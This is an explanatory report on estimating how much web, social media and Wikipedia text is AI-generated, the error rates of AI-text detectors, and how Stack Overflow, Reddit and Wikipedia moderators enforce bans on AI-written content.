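Visokay and colleagues applied a more elaborate version of this correction to 5.1 million web pages from about 506,000 sites. The pages came from 71 snapshots of the web that Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive, made between January 2019 and August 2026. The team estimates that about 24% of pages in the last snapshot contained text that a language model had written or edited.

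They obtained the error rates in three steps:

1. For false positives, they used the 30 snapshots from before 2022 and counted every flag as an error. They did this separately for different languages, lengths and kinds of site. The open Pangram model's rate was 4.5% on pages in English only, but 28.5% on pages that mixed English with another language.
2. Old pages can't show how much AI text a detector misses, so they used collections of texts with a known origin. The open Pangram model caught about 72% of fully AI-generated English texts. They left out one collection that resembled the model's training data. Including it would have raised this figure to 90% and lowered the final estimate by about a fifth.
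3. They allowed both error rates to have changed since 2021, and carried the uncertainty through to the result. This gave a range of 22.9% to 24.4%.

The first step would fail if the old pages already contained much AI text. The commercial detector Pangram 4 provides a check. Its sample included 1,593 old pages that the open model had flagged, and it flagged none of them.

The estimates for August 2026 differ greatly between kinds of page:

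| Kind of page | Share with AI-generated or AI-edited text |
|---|---|
| On the most central sites | 11.6% |
| On the least central sites | 27.5% |
| English only | 32.8% |
| No English | 17.0% |
| .com | 29.5% |
| .org | 14.6% |
| .edu | 6.1% |
| .gov | 5.8% |

Visokay and colleagues divided sites into six groups by how central they are. A site is central if many other well-connected sites link to it. The most central group includes WordPress.org, the Internet Archive and the European Union's site, while the least central is mostly small businesses, local organisations and personal pages. The two least central groups hold 70.5% of pages and account for 79% of the increase since December 2021. The gap between central and peripheral sites barely changed when the researchers compared pages with the same mix of languages, lengths and domain types.

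Growth in the overall share also accelerated, from 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025 to 8.1 points a year after that.

The narrow range around 24% makes the estimate look more certain than it is. If a detector misses more of the text from newer models, the flagged share falls just as it would if there were less AI text, and the researchers had to assume how much the detection rate might change. The fitted model also implies that Binoculars, their second detector, flagged AI-generated web pages hardly more often than human ones, so the result depends mostly on the open Pangram model. The figure for pages without English is even less reliable, because the open model caught only 36% of the non-English AI texts used to test it, and those texts came from 2023 models.

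*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, used the open Pangram model to check 490,000 English-language pages from the same archive. It found significant signs of AI in 10% of pages from July 2026, less than a third of Visokay and colleagues' figure for English. The share was 35% among pages known to have been published after ChatGPT's release, but only 10% to 15% of pages gave a publication date.

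Pew's 10% is the share of pages its detector flagged, and the lack of a correction for errors is unlikely to explain the gap on its own. The detector flagged about 1% of Pew's pages from before ChatGPT. If that was still its false positive rate in 2026, a true share of 32.8% would produce 10% only if the detector had caught 28% of the AI pages. The two teams also used different thresholds and prepared the text differently. Visokay and colleagues extracted each page's main text and required at least 500 characters. Pew used the archive's own plain-text files, which can include menus and other boilerplate that might dilute an AI-written passage. Until someone runs both methods on the same pages, the true figure for English could be well outside the range either study suggests.

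### Forums and social media

Neither study covers most social media, because Common Crawl can't collect posts behind a login. Two detector companies have published recent counts of social media posts, based on data from browser extensions that check posts as people scroll past them.

*Scrolling through ghosts* (Cui, 2026) reports that GPTZero's extension flagged 42% of LinkedIn posts, 25% of Facebook posts, 13% of X posts and about 5% of Reddit and YouTube posts between July and October 2026. LinkedIn's share had been about 30% in March, according to Bloomberg's *AI Writes Almost Half of LinkedIn Posts Despite Slop Crackdown* (2026). *AI Content Is Everywhere on Social Media, Especially LinkedIn* (Spero, 2026) reports that Pangram found a similar share for Reddit, 4.4%, in a sample of about a million posts from several platforms, all longer than 50 words.

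The agreement on Reddit is somewhat reassuring, but both companies sell detectors, and neither sample is random. People who install an AI detector may read different things from everyone else. The figures are also shares of posts that were flagged as AI-generated, so they include an unknown number of errors.

The base rate appears to vary a lot within one site. Pangram rated 11.6% of the posts that start a Reddit discussion as AI-written, but 98.1% of replies as human. Length explains part of the difference. The Decoder's *LinkedIn is the undisputed king of long form AI slop* reports that Pangram rated 3% of Reddit texts of 50 to 250 words as AI-written, and 13% of longer ones. But Spero reports that opening posts were about five times as likely to be AI-generated as replies of similar length.

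If AI really generated 11.6% of opening posts and 1.9% of replies, the detector from the first example, with its 1% false positive rate, would be right for 92% of flagged opening posts and 64% of flagged replies. A forum could avoid many false accusations by checking only opening posts.

Independent estimates for Reddit are older. La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025), in *Machines in the Crowd?*, ran Fast-DetectGPT on 9 million comments posted in 51 forums between 2022 and 2024. To limit false positives, they used a very high threshold and kept only comments of at least 250 tokens. AI text was rare overall, but it reached 8.5% of these comments on r/teenagers in February 2023 and 6.3% on r/askscience that July, while never exceeding 1.3% on r/politics. A small share of users often accounted for much of it.

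These figures may be too low, and not only because of the threshold. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) found that the same detector could not reliably detect comments written by four language models. Reddit texts from 2024–25 scored almost the same as those from 2021–22, but a detector that misses most AI comments would give that result whether such comments were rare or common.

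The correction can't make such a detector's estimate reliable, because it divides by the difference between the share of AI text the detector catches and the share of human text it flags. If these shares are 2% and 1%, the divisor is 0.01, and a change of 0.1 percentage points in the share of all posts flagged moves the estimate by 10 percentage points.

Wikipedia's long articles are easier to measure. Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff (2024), in *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia*, set the thresholds of GPTZero and Binoculars so that each flagged 1% of articles from before GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT. Both then flagged more than 5% of newly created English articles. That implies at least about 4% of the new articles were AI-generated, and more if the detectors missed any. The shares for German, French and Italian were lower. This early measurement doesn't describe Wikipedia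 in 2026.

### Useful totals from unreliable verdicts

Wu, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity*, ran the open Pangram model on 995,629 LinkedIn posts of at least 50 words from June 2025 to February 2026. The model put 23.16% of them in its highest class, "AI-generated". It also wrongly put 6.56% of 109,355 posts from before ChatGPT in that class.

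Wu and colleagues were studying how readers respond to AI writing, and used the old posts to check the detector. But their figures are enough for a rough correction. If the detector caught every AI-generated post, the true share was

(0.2316 − 0.0656) / (1 − 0.0656) ≈ 0.178

or about 18%. If it missed 28%, roughly as many as in Visokay and colleagues' tests, the true share was about 25%. That miss rate may not apply to LinkedIn, but an estimate of 18% to 25% is good enough to show that AI-generated posts had become common there.

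The same verdicts would be a poor basis for accusing anyone. If the true share is in that range, humans wrote 21% to 23% of the flagged posts, so an employer or moderator who acted on every flag would be wrong more than one time in five.

The correction subtracts the expected number of errors without identifying them. The forum in the first example can subtract 9,900 false flags from its total, but it can't tell which members received them. Opposite errors also cancel out in a total. If the detector flags one human post and misses one AI post, the count is still correct even though both posts were misclassified.

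Pew Research Center ran 62,370 of its pages through a second detector, the commercial Pangram 3.3. The two detectors produced similar totals and agreed on 96% of pages, but most pages were easy cases that both called human. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was only 0.61. If both flagged about the same number of pages, each detector called more than a third of the other's flagged pages human. Pew warns against treating the result for a single page as definitive.

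The contrast is even greater for web pages that mix English with another language. Visokay and colleagues estimate that 20.2% of these pages contain AI text, with a range of only 19.3% to 21.0%. But if the open Pangram model still flags 28.5% of the human-written ones, more than half of its flags are wrong, even if it catches every AI page. The researchers could allow for such a high error rate because they had thousands of old pages to measure it on. A moderator would need a similar sample of writing from the individual member, whose false positive rate may be far from the average.

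In October 2026, a few days after the Caine Prize for African Writing announced its winner, a journalist reported that a commercial detector had flagged nearly all of the winning story as AI-generated. The organisers put the story under review, and its author denied using AI. Visokay and colleagues note that no one had reached a conclusion by the time they wrote.

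## How do volunteer moderators judge posts without a reliable test?

Most volunteer moderators judge suspected AI posts themselves, by reading the text and looking at the account behind it. They rarely find out who wrote a post, so their error rate is hard to measure. In 2023, this uncertainty contributed to a strike on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, whose owner believed that moderators were suspending innocent people. Later research suggests that people with a lot of experience of AI writing can recognise it very well in full-length articles, but that ordinary readers can't.

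### The ban on Stack Overflow

Stack Overflow is the best-known of the 173 sites in the Stack Exchange network. One company owns the network, but volunteers do most of the moderating. Each site's members elect a few moderators with extra powers. Members earn reputation points for good answers, so they have a reason to post a lot of them.

Stack Overflow's moderators temporarily banned answers written with ChatGPT within a week of its release. *AI-generated answers temporarily banned on coding Q&A site Stack Overflow* (2022) reports that people were flooding the site with answers that the moderators said "have a high rate of being incorrect". The errors were hard to spot. Tech Newsday's *Stack Overflow temporarily suspend responses from OpenAI’s ChatGPT chatbot* (2022) notes that OpenAI had warned of "plausible-sounding but incorrect" answers.

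At first, the company helped enforce the ban. It let Stack Overflow's moderators suspend people for 30 days on a first offence, and it made new members wait 30 minutes between their first posts instead of 3.

### The company's private instruction

On May 29, 2023, Stack Exchange privately told moderators across its network to stop using detectors, and to stop suspending people for AI-generated content in general. It published the full text two months later (Stack Exchange, 2023). In the company's tests, detectors had wrongly flagged 32% of posts written before ChatGPT's release, with a margin of error of 6 percentage points. Flagging a post if either of two detectors flagged it raised the false positive rate to about 50%. Requiring both to agree lowered the rate to about 12%, which the company still considered too high.

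The instruction is also wrong to treat the 50% as the share of flagged posts that people had written, because that share depends on the base rate of AI-generated posts. But the company was right about the tools. One of the two was ZeroGPT, which also did badly in Dugan and colleagues' later test.

The company also suspected bias against non-native speakers of English. It couldn't see members' native languages, so it compared countries. Members in Pakistan received 3.6 times as many suspensions for AI use as their share of activity would predict. The ratio was 2.7 in Bangladesh, 1.75 in India and 0.6 in the United States. One commenter replied that people in some countries might use ChatGPT more, and the company's figures can't rule this out.

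From then on, moderators could accept only a member's voluntary admission as evidence of AI use, and they were not allowed to ask for one. Text obviously copied from a chatbot, such as a mention of its "knowledge cutoff date", counted as an admission. Writing style and the speed of someone's answers did not count, although unusual speed could be a reason to check the answers' quality. Moderators could still suspend people who kept posting poor answers, whether or not AI had written them.

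The next day, the company publicly posted a shorter and somewhat different version. *Stack Overflow Inc. changes policy regarding enforcement of AI-Generated posts* concludes that AI-generated posts were now effectively allowed if they met the sites' other rules.

### Were moderators suspending innocent people?

Philippe Beaudette, the company's vice president of community, made the accusation publicly. In a statement quoted in IT Brew's *Stack Overflow moderators strike after being told to let the ChatGPT flow* (2023), Beaudette wrote that "people with original questions and answers were summarily suspended". The detailed argument came in a post on the company's own site by Philippe, in *GPT on the platform*. It rests on three observations:

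1. Before the ban, about 0.4% of people who posted three or more answers in a week received a suspension within three weeks. Afterwards, 6.6% did.
2. AI-generated answers seemed too rare to explain this. The site saves drafts automatically as people type, so someone who pastes in a finished answer usually leaves fewer drafts. From the pattern of drafts, the company estimated that Stack Overflow was receiving 70 to 100 AI-generated answers a week. If all the suspensions had been correct, there should have been at least 330.
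3. When suspended members appealed, staff often couldn't confirm that they had used AI. With other kinds of suspension, this almost never happened.

The rise in suspensions is weak evidence of error. ChatGPT makes it easy to post many answers, so people who broke the rule would naturally be among the frequent answerers. Only 32% of the frequent answerers in a given week had been frequent answerers at any time in the previous eight weeks, so many could have been newcomers who were pasting from a chatbot.

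The gap between 100 and 330 is harder to dismiss, but it depends on the draft measure. Someone who pastes an AI answer and then edits it may leave as many drafts as someone who writes their own. The company checked the measure against others when AI answers were at their peak, and people could have changed their habits since. Philippe acknowledged this was possible but thought it unlikely.

Staff couldn't verify the suspensions on appeal, but that doesn't mean the suspensions were wrong. The problem was partly avoidable, because the company told staff in its internal guidance almost never to contact a moderator about a decision. They therefore reviewed suspensions without asking why the moderator had imposed them.

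Moderators replied that the company had tested the wrong thing. On the discussion pages of Server Fault, another site in the network, user162327 wrote that Stack Overflow's moderators had not relied mainly on detectors to remove posts, and that most or all of them had not used detectors at all. The user added that the tools' unreliability had been "plainly obvious" since about the second week. If so, a 32% false positive rate for software is weak evidence of how often the moderators themselves were wrong.

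The company had partly anticipated this reply, arguing in its instruction that people had learned what AI text "sounds like" from detectors that were often wrong. This is plausible, but the company never measured the effect. Philippe conceded that the company could not list the mistaken suspensions, because that would require a reliable way to tell who had used AI. The company wanted a false positive rate below 1 in 50, and estimated that even that rate would have meant about 150 wrongful suspensions on Stack Overflow in six months. Neither side could show whether the moderators met that standard.

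### The strike and the settlement

The strike began on June 5, 2023. Moderators and other contributors stopped reviewing posts, and volunteers switched off SmokeDetector, a bot that finds spam. The company told IT Brew that only 22% of moderators were taking part. A striker replied that most of the network's most active moderation teams had joined.

*AI Didn't Start the Fire* (Wu, Ajmani and colleagues, 2025) traces the conflict behind the strike to years of decisions that the company had made without consulting its volunteers. The researchers analysed 2,070 messages from the network's policy forum and interviewed 14 current and former users, moderators and employees. The AI policy set off the strike, and the difference between its private and public versions made people trust the company even less. Support for the strike therefore doesn't show how many contributors thought the moderators'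 judgements were accurate.

Negotiators reached an agreement on August 2, and the strike ended five days later. Stack Exchange then announced an interim policy that let moderators act on one strong sign of AI use or several weaker ones. Moderators didn't have to record the signs each time, but had to be able to name them if staff asked. The company also changed its guidance so that staff would contact moderators about unclear cases. Beaudette apologised to moderators who had read the May instruction as an accusation of racism.

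The list of signs is private at the moderators' request, because publishing it would help people avoid the signs. Wikipedia's editors, by contrast, publish their list. Someone who is wrongly suspended can't argue against a sign they don't know about, so they have to rely on staff to check the decision.

The company also agreed to test how well moderators recognise AI text. *Moderator run AI detection accuracy experiment results* describes the experiment, which started in September 2023. Moderators saw screenshots of posts, some from Stack Overflow and some generated with GPT-4, without the question or any information about the member. The test therefore measured how well they judged the text alone, which is only part of what they do on the site.

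The talks also led to a plan to warn people about the ban when they paste text into the answer box. Stack Overflow's moderators had found that many of the people they warned or suspended didn't know about the ban. *Proposed changes to Help Center articles to include mention of AI-generated content* (2024) describes drafting a help page to go with such a notice.

The ban was still in force in late 2025. Stack Overflow's *What is this site’s policy on content generated by generative artificial intelligence* covers anything written "in part or in whole" with a tool that responds to prompts. Moderators will probably delete such a post, along with any reputation points it earned, and can suspend people who keep breaking the rule. Accuracy is no longer the only reason given. The page also says that people come to the site for answers written and checked by a human, and that they could have asked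 a chatbot themselves. The company has been experimenting with AI-generated answers elsewhere in the network, according to DevClass' *Stack Exchange dabbles with AI answers*.

The ban seems to have both helped and harmed Stack Overflow. *Unraveling the Impact* compared the site with a programming forum on Reddit. After the ban, Stack Overflow's answers received more upvotes, which suggests that members found them better, but people posted fewer questions and answers. Fewer people seem to have contributed for the first time, too. The missing newcomers may be people who would have pasted from ChatGPT, or people driven away by the rule or a wrongful suspension.

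### What Reddit moderators looked for

Lloyd and colleagues interviewed 15 Reddit moderators during and just after the strike, before today's detectors existed. The moderators' forums all restricted AI, so the interviews don't show what moderators in general thought.

Ten of the 15 moderators worried that AI posts would damage relations between members, and nine said the posts were low quality. Eight had seen people use AI maliciously. In the largest forums, some accounts posted generated comments to collect karma, Reddit's reputation points, and then used their apparent standing to influence political discussions. On r/CryptoCurrency, promoters disguised advertising for a coin as a member's own research.

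The moderators relied on four main kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | Moderators who mentioned it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Patterns in the text | 12 | The post makes the same point again and again |
| The member's account | 6 | The post reads very differently from the member's other comments |
| The forum's usual style | 4 | An answer is much more formal than regular members' answers |
| False information | 4 | A post describes a 16th-century painter whom no expert has heard of |

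Factual errors and an unusual style have become less useful as evidence of AI text, because language models now make fewer errors and can imitate a forum's style if someone gives them examples. An unusual style can also mean that the writer is new to the forum or to English. An account's history is harder to fake, but a newcomer doesn't have one, and an account that has always posted AI text will look consistent.

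Judging posts this way is slow. Three moderators said AI had added to their workload, and one from r/AskHistorians explained that a member can paste in an answer almost instantly, while a moderator has to read all of it. Some moderators programmed AutoModerator, a Reddit bot that scans new posts, to look for suspicious features. Six moderators pasted posts into detectors by hand but didn't fully trust the results. An r/WritingPrompts moderator had tried a detector that flagged every poem as AI-generated.

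The moderators were also afraid of accusing the wrong person. One from r/explainlikeimfive, where members explain things in simple terms, said the team might watch a suspected member for a while before banning them. A moderator of r/changemyview treated a detector's result as only part of the evidence and added, "We always try to talk to the user."

Despite this caution, most of the moderators were confident that their methods worked, and Lloyd and colleagues worried that these moderators seemed unaware of possible bias. Moderators get little feedback on their mistakes. If they remove a post written by a person, the author may just leave, and if they miss an AI post, they may never learn of it. Seven said that AI posts had become less common since their forums adopted rules, but they would have had the same impression if the posts had only become harder to recognise.

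Some moderators now use a language model for the first check. In *Forums that forbid AI content… How's it going?*, the moderator of a small forum describes an automated system, based on GPT 5.5, that checks new members' topics in the main categories. It flags suspicious topics and politely explains why, and human moderators can reverse its decisions. The moderator says the system has been "very accurate" and has saved time and arguments. But wrongly flagged members don't always complain, so a lack of complaints would not show that the system is accurate.

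### How well do people recognise AI text?

The best evidence for human judgement comes from Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*. They paid people to read 300 non-fiction articles, decide whether a person or a model had written each one, and explain each decision in a paragraph. The AI articles came from GPT-4o, Claude and o1. The majority vote of five people who often used language models for writing, but had no training in detection, was wrong about only one of the 300 articles. That was better than most of the detectors in the study.

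With only 300 articles, the true error rate of such a panel could be as high as about 1.6%. The result also combines five opinions, and a single reader can be much less reliable than the panel. If each reader were right 90% of the time and their errors were independent, a majority of the five would be wrong less than 1% of the time.

Voting helps much less if everyone makes the same mistakes, as ordinary readers seem to. Stanford's AI research institute, HAI, describes an experiment by the deception researcher Jeff Hancock and others in which participants tended to give the same verdicts. The verdicts were often wrong because participants relied on the same flawed assumptions about how AI writes. Asking more such people would mostly make a wrong answer look more certain. Hancock also warns that developers could train a model to exploit these assumptions, so that its text seems more human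 than text written by a person.

The two studies are compatible because they tested different people on different material. Which findings apply better to a forum depends on which group its moderators resemble. Someone who uses chatbots every day and reads hundreds of posts a week may be closer to Russell and colleagues' experts. But those experts judged whole articles, and a forum comment offers much less evidence. The models have also changed since the studies were done.

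Elmas (2026), in *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May — For Now*, studied the collective judgement of r/RealOrAI, a Reddit forum whose members try to work out whether media, mostly images and video, are real. In some posts, the submitter already knows the answer and challenges the others to guess. After 12 hours, a bot summarises the members' opinions and reveals the answer if the submitter has supplied it.

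Elmas found 285 challenges with both a known answer and a community verdict:

| | Community said AI | Community said real |
|---|---|---|
| 166 real items | 55 | 111 |
| 119 AI-generated items | 95 | 24 |

The community was right 72.3% of the time, but it wrongly labeled a third of the real items as AI. The odds of a false accusation also rose by about 16% a month over the year. Members' success at catching AI items rose at a similar rate, so they seem to have become more suspicious of everything rather than better at telling the two apart.

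These error rates may be higher than for ordinary pictures, because people probably choose challenges that are hard to guess, such as real photographs that look fake. The rates also can't be applied to text, but the growing suspicion resembles what Gilbert describes on r/AskHistorians.

About 70% of the members' comments that gave a reason pointed to something visible or audible, such as odd lighting or anatomy. Only 4% traced the item to its source, which is usually much better evidence. Source checks were 4.3 times as common in the bot's summaries as in individual comments, so discussion helped bring out the better evidence. For a forum post, the closest equivalent of a source check would be to open the sources it cites.

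### What a minute per post allows

Suppose a volunteer spends one minute on each of 1,000 posts, of which 50 are AI-generated. The volunteer recognises 80% of the AI posts and wrongly suspects 5% of the human ones. These rates are hypothetical, but they would be respectable for a quick reading. The volunteer suspects 40 AI posts and about 48 human ones, so people wrote more than half of the suspected posts.

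A second kind of evidence can make these judgments much more accurate. Suppose the volunteer acts only if the account also looks suspicious, which is the case for 80% of the AI posts and 10% of the human ones. If the two kinds of evidence are independent, 32 AI posts and about 5 human ones remain, so about 13% of the suspicions are wrong. Stack Exchange's rule about several weak signs follows the same logic.

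This calculation holds only if the signs are independent. Formal phrasing, neat structure and stock transitions may all come from the same writing lessons, so finding three in one post is not much stronger evidence than finding one. A new member who is still learning English may have both an unusual style and a short history, so their risk of being falsely accused is higher than calculated.

More readers can also help, if they know AI writing well. Five people reading all 1,000 posts for a minute each would take about 83 hours in total. Reading only the 88 suspected posts would take them a little over 7 hours, plus the 17 hours for the first check. They should decide separately before comparing notes, so that one confident moderator doesn't persuade the rest.

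In a minute, a moderator can spot a leftover chatbot phrase, look at a member's recent posts or open one citation, but that isn't enough time to justify a ban based on style alone. A moderator who only suspects AI use can ask the member how they wrote the post, or wait for more posts, as the team at r/explainlikeimfive did.

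## How does Wikipedia enforce its ban on AI-written articles?

The English-language Wikipedia has banned most AI writing in its articles since March 2026. Volunteers enforce the ban largely by checking sources and looking at the same person's other additions. Because every claim in an article should have a published source that anyone can look up, editors can settle some cases that a forum moderator could not. Wiki Education, an organisation that trains new editors, has also tried using a detector to choose which texts to check.

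### Deletion without a discussion

Deleting a Wikipedia article normally requires a seven-day discussion, according to heise online's *Wikipedia responds to AI flood with new rapid deletion policy*. In August 2025, editors adopted a rule called G15 that lets administrators delete some AI-generated pages without that discussion. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt ‘Speedy Deletion’ Policy for AI Slop Articles* attributes the rule to concern that people could generate bogus content faster than editors could delete it.

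According to Slashdot's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt 'Speedy Deletion' Policy for AI Slop Articles*, G15 accepted two kinds of evidence:

- part of a chatbot's reply to its user, such as "Here is your Wikipedia article on"
- fabricated citations, either to papers that don't exist or to sources on an unrelated subject, such as beetle research in an article on computer science

G15 applies to AI-generated pages that nobody has reviewed. A chatbot's greeting left in an article and a citation to a non-existent paper are both evidence that AI wrote the page and that nobody checked it. An administrator can confirm either one without judging the writing style.

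*維基百科志工清理AI文章，偵測後仍要逐項查來源* (林, 2026) describes the speedy deletion rule as it stood in October 2026. The evidence then also included odd technical markup of the kind chatbots leave behind. Administrators have to rule out innocent causes such as typing errors and dead links, and one bad citation isn't enough to delete a page. A detector score, however high, is not a valid reason for speedy deletion. The page's creator can object before the deletion and ask for a review afterwards.

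These conditions protect human writers, but they also mean G15 covers few cases. According to Wikipedia's information page on large language models, editors use G15 only in exceptional cases. They send most suspect articles through the ordinary deletion process, or move them into a space for drafts if someone seems likely to fix them.

### What the ban covers

Editors first adopted a rule against using language models to generate new articles "from scratch" on November 24, 2025 (quoted in Willison, 2025). It did not cover additions to existing articles. AI-related complaints kept growing, and editors accepted a broader ban on March 20, 2026, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*.

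Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models prohibits using them to "generate or rewrite article content", with two exceptions. Editors may ask a model to suggest corrections to their own writing, if they review the suggestions and the model adds no content. They may also use one to translate an article from another language's Wikipedia, under separate guidance. InternetUA's *Українська Вікіпедія заборонила писати статті за допомогою ШІ* (2026) reports that the Ukrainian Wikipedia adopted a similar rule in May and requires translators to know both languages.

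The ban makes only a small exception for corrections. An early wording allowed "refinements", but the version in Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026), a week after the vote, allows only "basic copyedits". According to the information page, this means spelling, punctuation, simple formatting and occasional minor repairs, such as splitting an overlong sentence. Anything that needs real rephrasing counts as rewriting, so someone who drafts a paragraph and asks a chatbot to make it read better has broken the rule, even if they supplied every fact themselves.

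Wikipedia's rule in effect bans AI wording, and that kind of rule suits a detector best. But Wikipedia permits some AI translations, in which a model chooses most of the words, so proof that a model produced the wording wouldn't always prove a violation.

### Evidence against a person and evidence against a text

The guideline requires "more evidence than just stylistic or linguistic signs" for sanctions, because some people naturally write like a language model. Editors should also consider whether the text follows Wikipedia's content policies and what else the person has recently edited. For example, a dozen long articles in one afternoon, with citations that don't match the text, would be a much better reason for a block than a single paragraph containing the word "pivotal".

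According to the information page, editors who are certain or nearly certain that a model wrote some text can remove it without first finding a particular false or unsupported claim. Anyone who wants to keep the text has to show that it complies. Editors often can't be that sure, according to the page, but in many cases they can, such as when someone who has created many articles admits to using AI when asked.

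Editors can also remove a person's earlier work in bulk. Wikipedia's guideline on presumptive removal of AI-generated content lets them undo a series of edits without reviewing each one, under these conditions:

1. The person is under a block for AI use, is inactive, or admits using AI and agrees to the clean-up. Otherwise, editors must have agreed on the removal at a noticeboard.
2. If the person is still blocked, they have had time to appeal, usually about a week, and no appeal is under way.
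3. The edits match the timing and pattern of others that editors have judged very likely to be AI-generated.

If the person who used AI was the only significant contributor to an article, editors can propose deleting it. After five days, an administrator checks whether the article meets the conditions for deletion. Anyone may restore the text if they review all its content and sources and take responsibility for it.

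Some human writing will probably disappear this way. A person counts as inactive after making no more than five edits to articles in 30 days, so someone could return from a long holiday to find their work gone. To get it back, they don't have to prove that they wrote it, which would often be impossible, but they do have to go through the sources again. That could take days if the removal covered many articles.

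### The list of signs

The volunteer group WikiProject AI Cleanup keeps a public list of patterns its members have seen in AI-generated articles. Wikipedia's advice page on signs of AI writing illustrates these patterns with real examples, including an article that described the founding of Catalonia's statistics office as "a pivotal moment in the evolution of regional statistics in Spain". Other signs include travel-brochure adjectives, opinions credited to unnamed experts, and sentences that end with a comment such as "highlighting its importance".

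According to the page, such phrases are common because models tend to replace specific, unusual facts with general statements that would fit many subjects. The "inventor of the first train-coupling device" might become "a revolutionary titan of industry". Losing the fact harms an encyclopedia more than the inflated phrase does. The page therefore asks editors not to fix only the style, which would leave the errors in place and make them harder to find.

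The list is advice, not policy, and it comes with several warnings. People also use all of these phrases, which models learned from human writing, including Wikipedia's. Detectors make a significant number of mistakes, so editors shouldn't rely on them alone. Editors shouldn't trust their own judgement too far either. In research cited on the page, heavy users of language models classified articles correctly about 90% of the time. According to the page, this means that an expert who tags ten pages has probably made one false accusation.

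That last figure is too optimistic for someone who reads every new page, because people write most new pages. If 5% were AI-generated, which is close to Brooks and colleagues' 2024 estimate for new articles, about two-thirds of the expert's tags would be wrong. That figure holds only if half of the pages are AI-generated, which might be true of pages that other editors have already reported.

Under the clean-up group's guide, as 林 summarises it, editors therefore use the signs only to choose which sentences to check. They then open the cited sources, look at the contributor's other recent additions, and talk to the contributor before doing anything else. In an article on the beetle *Estola albosignata*, the German and French sources cited for an AI-written passage were real but irrelevant, and the French one was about a different organism.

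Since September 24, 2026, the English Wikipedia has also warned people when they paste in text from a chatbot. The warning relies on information about the text's origin that is sometimes copied along with text from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot or DeepSeek. The person can remove the text or keep it and give a reason. This method doesn't depend on writing style, but it misses any text pasted without this information.

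Careful rules don't always prevent bad experiences, and disputes about who wrote something can be hard to end. In *Forums that forbid AI content… How's it going?*, a Wikipedia editor of 16 years reports being wrongly accused of adding AI text to an article. The editor says complaints to Wikipedia's arbitration committee and to the foundation that runs the site failed. The editor also describes a dispute over an article on Fern Cave, a site important to the Modoc people of California, in which the author had to deny four times that they had used AI. Another editor had hidden text in the discussion to detect chatbot-written replies, but it detected none. This is only one side of the story.

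### Wiki Education's check of 178 articles

Wiki Education runs courses in which students, most of them at universities, write for Wikipedia. It brings in about 19% of all new active editors on the English site. Its January 2026 report, *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*, describes how staff noticed more and more signs of AI in early 2025 and tried several detectors. They chose Pangram and ran it on all 3,078 new articles that participants had created since 2022.

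Pangram flagged 178 of them, or about 6%. None dated from before ChatGPT's release, and the share rose with each term afterward. About half the staff then spent a month comparing the flagged articles with their sources.

Only 7% of the flagged articles had invented sources, fewer than expected. More than two-thirds had plausible sentences that cited real, relevant sources, but the sources didn't include the information. In most of the flagged articles, nearly every cited sentence had this problem. Such a sentence may still be correct, but readers can't confirm it from the source.

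G15's test for fabricated citations would have caught only about 12 of these 178 articles (7%). An editor who checked only that the sources existed would have passed most of the rest. Staff had to read the sources. They moved some articles back to practice pages, cut others to a few sentences and proposed deleting the worst. Other Wikipedia editors reversed several of those proposals.

The check doesn't show how well a flag predicts unsupported claims, because Wiki Education reports no similar check of the 2,900 articles that Pangram didn't flag. Students also misread sources when they write without AI, so some of those articles may contain unsupported claims too. The reviewers knew that Pangram had flagged the texts they were reading, which may have made them stricter.

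### Alerts to new editors

Starting in the second half of 2025, Wiki Education ran participants' edits through Pangram in near real time. When Pangram flagged an edit, the participant got an automatic email and the staff got a notice. Wiki Education also told participants, in new training material, never to paste a chatbot's text into Wikipedia.

Pangram produced 1,406 alerts in those six months. Only 314 concerned live articles, and most of the others came from early exercises on practice pages. Some of the alerts on these exercises were false alarms. Pangram had trouble with bibliographies, which mix sentences with formatted citations, and with outlines made up of headings, bullet points and fragments. Wiki Education switched off the alert emails for the bibliography and outline exercises and changed its software to send Pangram only the plain prose.

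A few alerts were right about the text but pointed to the wrong person. Participants had copied a section from an existing article to work on, and someone else had already added AI text to it. The article's editing history usually shows who added the text, which a detector can't determine.

Many participants said they had only used Grammarly, a writing tool, to correct their text. In Wiki Education's experience, Pangram never flagged Grammarly's smallest corrections, but it did flag text produced with the tool's more advanced writing features. This is compatible with the high flag rates Karr and colleagues found for "light" edits, since their prompt asked for better prose as well as correct grammar. It also roughly matches Wikipedia's current distinction between copyediting and rewriting.

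Staff remove flagged text from live articles first and investigate afterwards. Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026) stresses that a flag isn't proof of AI use. The text may go back only if the participant confirms each claim and quotes the paragraph in the source that supports it. This applies even if they wrote every word themselves.

The flag thus determines only which text gets checked, and what happens to that text depends on its sources. A wrongly flagged student has to do extra work but doesn't have to prove that they didn't use AI. The method is also more lenient than the March guideline, which bans generated text even when its citations are sound. Instructors seem to have accepted it. Of those who received alerts and answered a survey, 87% rated the messages somewhat or very useful. One of them, Whitney Lew James, a writing teacher at the University of Notre Dame,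 said in Wiki Education's *Wikipedia in the age of generative AI* (2026) that she handles flagged work "very carefully".

### Did the alerts reduce AI use?

Wiki Education supported 6,357 new editors in fall 2025. Pangram flagged text that 5% of them had added to live articles, and 3% of them received more than one alert of any kind. Based on the earlier trend, the organisation had expected about 25% to add AI text to live articles, and it credits the alerts and training with the lower rate.

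The expected 25% is an extrapolation, though, and every participant was in the new system, so there was no control group to show how many would have used AI that term without it. Still, the gap is large enough that, if the forecast was right and behaviour hadn't changed, Pangram must have suddenly begun to miss four out of five people it would previously have caught.

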